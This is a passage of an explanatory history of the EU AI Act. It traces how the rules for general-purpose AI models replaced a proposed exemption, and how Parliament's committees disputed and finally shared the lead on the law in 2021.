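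People in the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about much more capable AI, disagreed about whether the article mattered. Some thought it did, because a major government was considering rules for general AI for the first time. A separate article also gave lawmakers a place to put duties for these systems without burdening everyone else. Others replied that a definition based on translation and image recognition had little to do with advanced AI. One view was that having no rules was better than having unsuitable ones, since the high-risk requirements fitted general systems badly and lawmakers could still write better rules later.

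The most practical suggestion was to make developers look for high-risk uses of their models and check them against the EU's public database. If OpenAI noticed a customer using its model to mark essays and found no such system registered, it would have to tell the authorities. This would have met CIPL's objection that a developer cannot foresee every use, because developers would only have had to notice existing uses. It would also have meant closer monitoring of customers, and it could not have worked for models that people downloaded and ran on their own computers.

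The EU AI Act Newsletter started too late to report the text as news, and the Future of Life Institute did not mention the abandoned exemption in issue 19.

### From exemption to obligations

Article 52a lasted less than six months as the presidency's position. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that France proposed deleting it on 13 May 2022. Three new articles would instead cover general purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" and give their developers some of the duties of a high-risk provider. OpenAI would have had duties because GPT-3 could be used to mark essays, even if nobody had yet used it that way. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that member states discussed the French text on 17 May.

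France made this proposal six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success cannot explain it. FLI had been lobbying for the change, but the timing alone does not show that FLI caused it.

The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022) records that the governments agreed their negotiating position on that date. They left the details to implementing acts, while Parliament wanted the law itself to set requirements for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. A Council of the EU paper from the 2023 negotiations sets the two approaches side by side, the Council's in Article 4b and Parliament's in Article 28b. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 with specific rules for general-purpose AI models and, as JD Supra reported, stricter ones for models that pose systemic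 risks.

The adopted Act therefore regulates the model itself, regardless of how customers use it. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on FLI's website in *AI Act Documents*, requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A program that only recognises speech would not qualify, although Slovenia's preamble would have counted it as general purpose. The final text, available in the AGORA database, keeps more of Slovenia's position on national security than of its Article 52a. It leaves member states' powers in that area untouched.

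The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though Dipshan noted in *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act* that models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. When the Council of the EU described the timetable in 2025, these duties were in force but most of the high-risk rules were not. Article 52a would have placed all the duties on the company selling the essay marker and none on OpenAI, but in practice OpenAI's duties took effect before that company's.

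Whether the duties work depends partly on enforcement. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* considers the rules a significant shift towards regulating AI before problems occur, but raises doubts about their enforcement. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It has had that power since 2 August 2026, a deadline that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* previewed in June.

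## The dispute over which committee would lead in Parliament

While Slovenia was rewriting the proposal for the governments, the European Parliament had barely started on it. From April to December 2021, its committees disagreed about which of them should be in charge.

### How Parliament assigns a law

Parliament had twenty standing committees in 2021, and its Rules of Procedure list each one's subjects. When several committees claim the same proposal, the committee chairs first try to settle the matter among themselves. If they fail, it goes to the Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups. In June 2022, for example, the Conference gave a law on semiconductors to the industry committee (ITRE) after ITRE failed to agree with JURI and IMCO, according to Agence Europe's *Chips Act, European Parliament Conference of Presidents confirms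 Industry and Research Committee*.

The lead role is worth contesting because the lead committee's rapporteur usually heads the team that negotiates with the Council, and the committee's members vote on every amendment before the text reaches the full Parliament. A committee that only gives an opinion can propose amendments, but the lead committee can vote them down.

The rules in force in 2021 also allowed committees to share responsibility for a law. Under Rule 57, a committee could become "associated" with the lead committee and gain exclusive control of certain articles. The lead committee then had to accept the associated committee's amendments to those articles without a vote. Under Rule 58, two or more committees could lead together and vote jointly on a single report. Committees sought both arrangements in January 2022, when IMCO was in line to handle a law on political advertising.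 *Highlights from the Past Week*, a bulletin from the German internet industry association eco, reported that the culture committee (CULT) wanted to lead jointly, while LIBE asked to be associated and to control the parts on data protection.

### From April to December

Parliament provisionally assigned the AI Act proposal to IMCO, with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, as rapporteur. Five other political groups named members to negotiate with him. The assignment was still provisional in November, according to *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The briefing listed a draft report as the next step, but negotiations to produce one had not begun.

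Several committees objected to IMCO leading alone. By 14 October a solution had been proposed, but according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), it seemed to have revived the conflict. The Conference of Presidents had a similar problem with the EU's package of climate laws, and on the same day it again postponed dividing that package among committees. In Agence Europe's *Fit for 55, European Parliament Conference of Presidents postpones decision* (2021), one source blamed a lack of time and another blamed a disagreement between the political groups. The groups may have negotiated over the AI Act and the climate package together, but there is no evidence that they did.

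Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was among those who complained about the deadlock. He wanted his own committee, JURI, to lead. He was also rapporteur for AIDA, a temporary special committee on AI, and in his draft report for it in early November he called for an end to the conflicts over responsibility that were paralysing Parliament's negotiations, eco reported.

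The group leaders were due to discuss the deadlock on 18 November, and eco thought IMCO and LIBE would most likely share the lead. The leaders did not agree to this until the evening of 1 December, according to Table.Media. Benifei kept his role for IMCO. LIBE's rapporteur was Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal from the Renew Europe group and a former interior minister. He already chaired AIDA, whose members had elected him by acclamation at its first meeting, according to the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*.

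### Product safety or fundamental rights

The group leaders meet in private, but the proposal itself shows what each committee could have argued.

IMCO could cite the law's structure to support its claim to lead. The Commission had based the law mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the single market. Most of the articles followed the EU's product safety rules, which IMCO knew well. A single lead committee would also have worked faster and been less likely to produce an inconsistent text.

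LIBE could base its claim to lead on what some of the systems do. The Commission had added Article 16, on data protection, as a second legal basis because it wanted to limit how police use live face recognition. Three of the eight high-risk areas (biometric identification, law enforcement and migration) were part of LIBE's usual work. The essay marker is clearly a product that a school buys. Software that helps a border force assess asylum seekers is also a product, but asylum seekers do not buy it and cannot choose a different one.

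JURI's best argument was its record. It had drafted Parliament's 2017 request for rules on robotics and both of its 2020 requests for AI laws, one on ethical principles and one, written by Voss, on liability. But the Commission had left liability for a separate law, which weakened JURI's claim.

LIBE had a strong case for sharing the lead, because with IMCO alone in charge, a consumer protection committee would have led work on the rules for when police may scan faces in public. Its case for leading alone was much weaker, since most of the text did not concern policing.

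The two rapporteurs did not divide along these lines, however. At the first joint meeting, Benifei, from the single-market committee, complained that the draft had too many exemptions for live face recognition. He also objected that providers could assess most high-risk systems themselves, even where the systems threatened fundamental rights. According to eco, the Commission official Roberto Viola replied that self-certification was not an easy option, because manufacturers would be liable and users could claim compensation. Before the meeting, Tudorache, from the civil liberties committee, had spoken of balancing fundamental rights against Europe's competitiveness in a statement for Parliament's press service. The joint lead probably made more difference to the votes, because members of both committees now decided on the amendments.

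### What each committee received

| Committee | Role | Its part of the law | Rapporteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | Joint lead | The whole text, apart from articles under others' exclusive control | Brando Benifei |
| LIBE | Joint lead | The same | Dragoş Tudorache |
| JURI | Associated | Exclusive control of information for users, human oversight, transparency duties for systems such as chatbots, and codes of conduct | Axel Voss |
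| ITRE | Associated | Exclusive control of accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and measures for small firms; a say on data governance, conformity and the definition of AI | Eva Maydell |
| CULT | Associated | A say on the definition of AI | Marcel Kolaja |
| Environment (ENVI) | Opinion | No exclusive control | Susana Solís Pérez |
| Transport (TRAN) | Opinion | No exclusive control | Josianne Cutajar |

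The division of subjects is as reported by eco, and the roles and names are from minutes published by the European Parliament (2022). Table.Media reported that ITRE and CULT had named their rapporteurs by 17 December, barely two weeks after the settlement.

eco described JURI as left with "only individual articles" and Voss as somewhat unhappy. He did better than that suggests. JURI's articles included some that mattered a great deal to ordinary users, such as how closely a teacher would have to supervise the essay marker. Voss also became a shadow rapporteur in LIBE, negotiating on behalf of the EPP, so he had a place in one of the lead committees as well.

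JURI voted on its opinion on 12 September 2022 and passed all the compromise amendments on the articles it controlled. One made the level of human oversight proportionate to a system's risks, and another allowed deepfakes in creative or satirical work if the maker flagged them. *Policy brief on the state of play of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the public affairs consultancy Grayling, said that some of JURI's decisions would "definitely" end up in Parliament's position because of the committee's exclusive control.

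### What the delay cost

The group leaders settled the dispute seven months and ten days after the Commission proposed the law. IMCO and LIBE held their first joint meeting about the law on 25 January 2022, more than nine months after the proposal.

By then the Council presidencies had redrafted Articles 1 to 15, from the definition of AI to the main requirements for high-risk systems. France's mid-January text had softened the demand for error-free data, requiring it only "to the best extent possible", as eco reported. So the governments had begun to compromise on CIPL's main complaint about data before Parliament's lead committees had held a joint meeting.

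ENVI kept working during the dispute. It had appointed Solís Pérez in September 2021, and she presented a draft opinion in January 2022, before the lead committees met. She wanted the law to treat risks to the environment as grounds for classing a system as high-risk, alongside risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But people outside Parliament had to wait for a hearing with the lead committees. The hearing at which FLI's Max Tegmark spoke took place on 21 March 2022, eleven months after the proposal.

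The dispute was unusually long, though other laws had similar ones. Agence Europe reported that the Conference of Presidents settled responsibility for the Just Transition Fund, which supports regions that depend on fossil fuels, on 7 May 2020. That was less than four months after the Commission had proposed the fund. Settling responsibility for the semiconductor law took nearly five months.

It is less clear that the dispute delayed the AI Act itself. Parliament and the Council could not start negotiating until both had a position, and the Council agreed its position only on 6 December 2022. Benifei and Tudorache originally planned for the full Parliament to vote on 9 November 2022, which would have been before the Council agreed its position, despite the lost months. Parliament voted seven months later than planned, partly because of new disagreements, such as how strictly to supervise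 companies testing AI in regulatory sandboxes.

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its legislative tracker. If the committees had started in April 2021 and worked at the same pace, the vote would have come around November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The adopted position included duties for foundation models and extra transparency rules for generative ones such as ChatGPT. An earlier position might have had weaker rules or none, so people who wanted such rules, including FLI, may have benefited from the delay. This is speculative, because France had already proposed duties for general purpose systems in May 2022, and members of Parliament could have done the same without ChatGPT.

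### New rules and another dispute

In October 2022, Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* reported on rules intended to prevent another such dispute and opened with the AI Act as an example.

The committees disagreed again about who should lead when the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. On 17 December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* that Parliament had confirmed IMCO and LIBE as joint leads. Settling the question took about four weeks this time. The new rules, under which the joint procedure is now Rule 59, may have helped, but Parliament could also copy its arrangement from 2021. The rapporteurs for the amendments were Arba Kokalari for IMCO and Michael McNamara for LIBE (European Parliament, 2026).

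### Following the dispute from outside Brussels

Uuk's newsletter started about three months too late to report the settlement. It could have helped readers outside Brussels, because much of the trade press's coverage was behind a paywall and the free sources were easy to misread. eco headed its item on the settlement "Parliament approves report", although Parliament had only decided who would write one. The same bulletin reproduced a draft agenda for IMCO's meeting on 9 December that still named IMCO as the only committee responsible.

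Anyone hoping to change the law also had to know which member to approach. A teachers' union that wanted stronger human oversight of AI systems that mark essays might have written to Benifei, who had been named on the file from the start. After 1 December, Voss was the better person to contact. He invited comments from businesses and the public until 14 February 2022, and de la Prida co-wrote a notice urging companies to respond. Voss also asked about the definition of AI and the choice of high-risk systems, but JURI could only advise on those subjects. A company that replied only to him might not have reached the committees with the final say.

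Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, explained the outcome to its volunteers in its policy letter at the end of January. Dimi and Anna (2022) wrote that the Act had "finally found its home" and listed the provisions that JURI controlled. They were still trying to work out which duties would apply to a bot that Wikipedia volunteers had written to catch vandalism.
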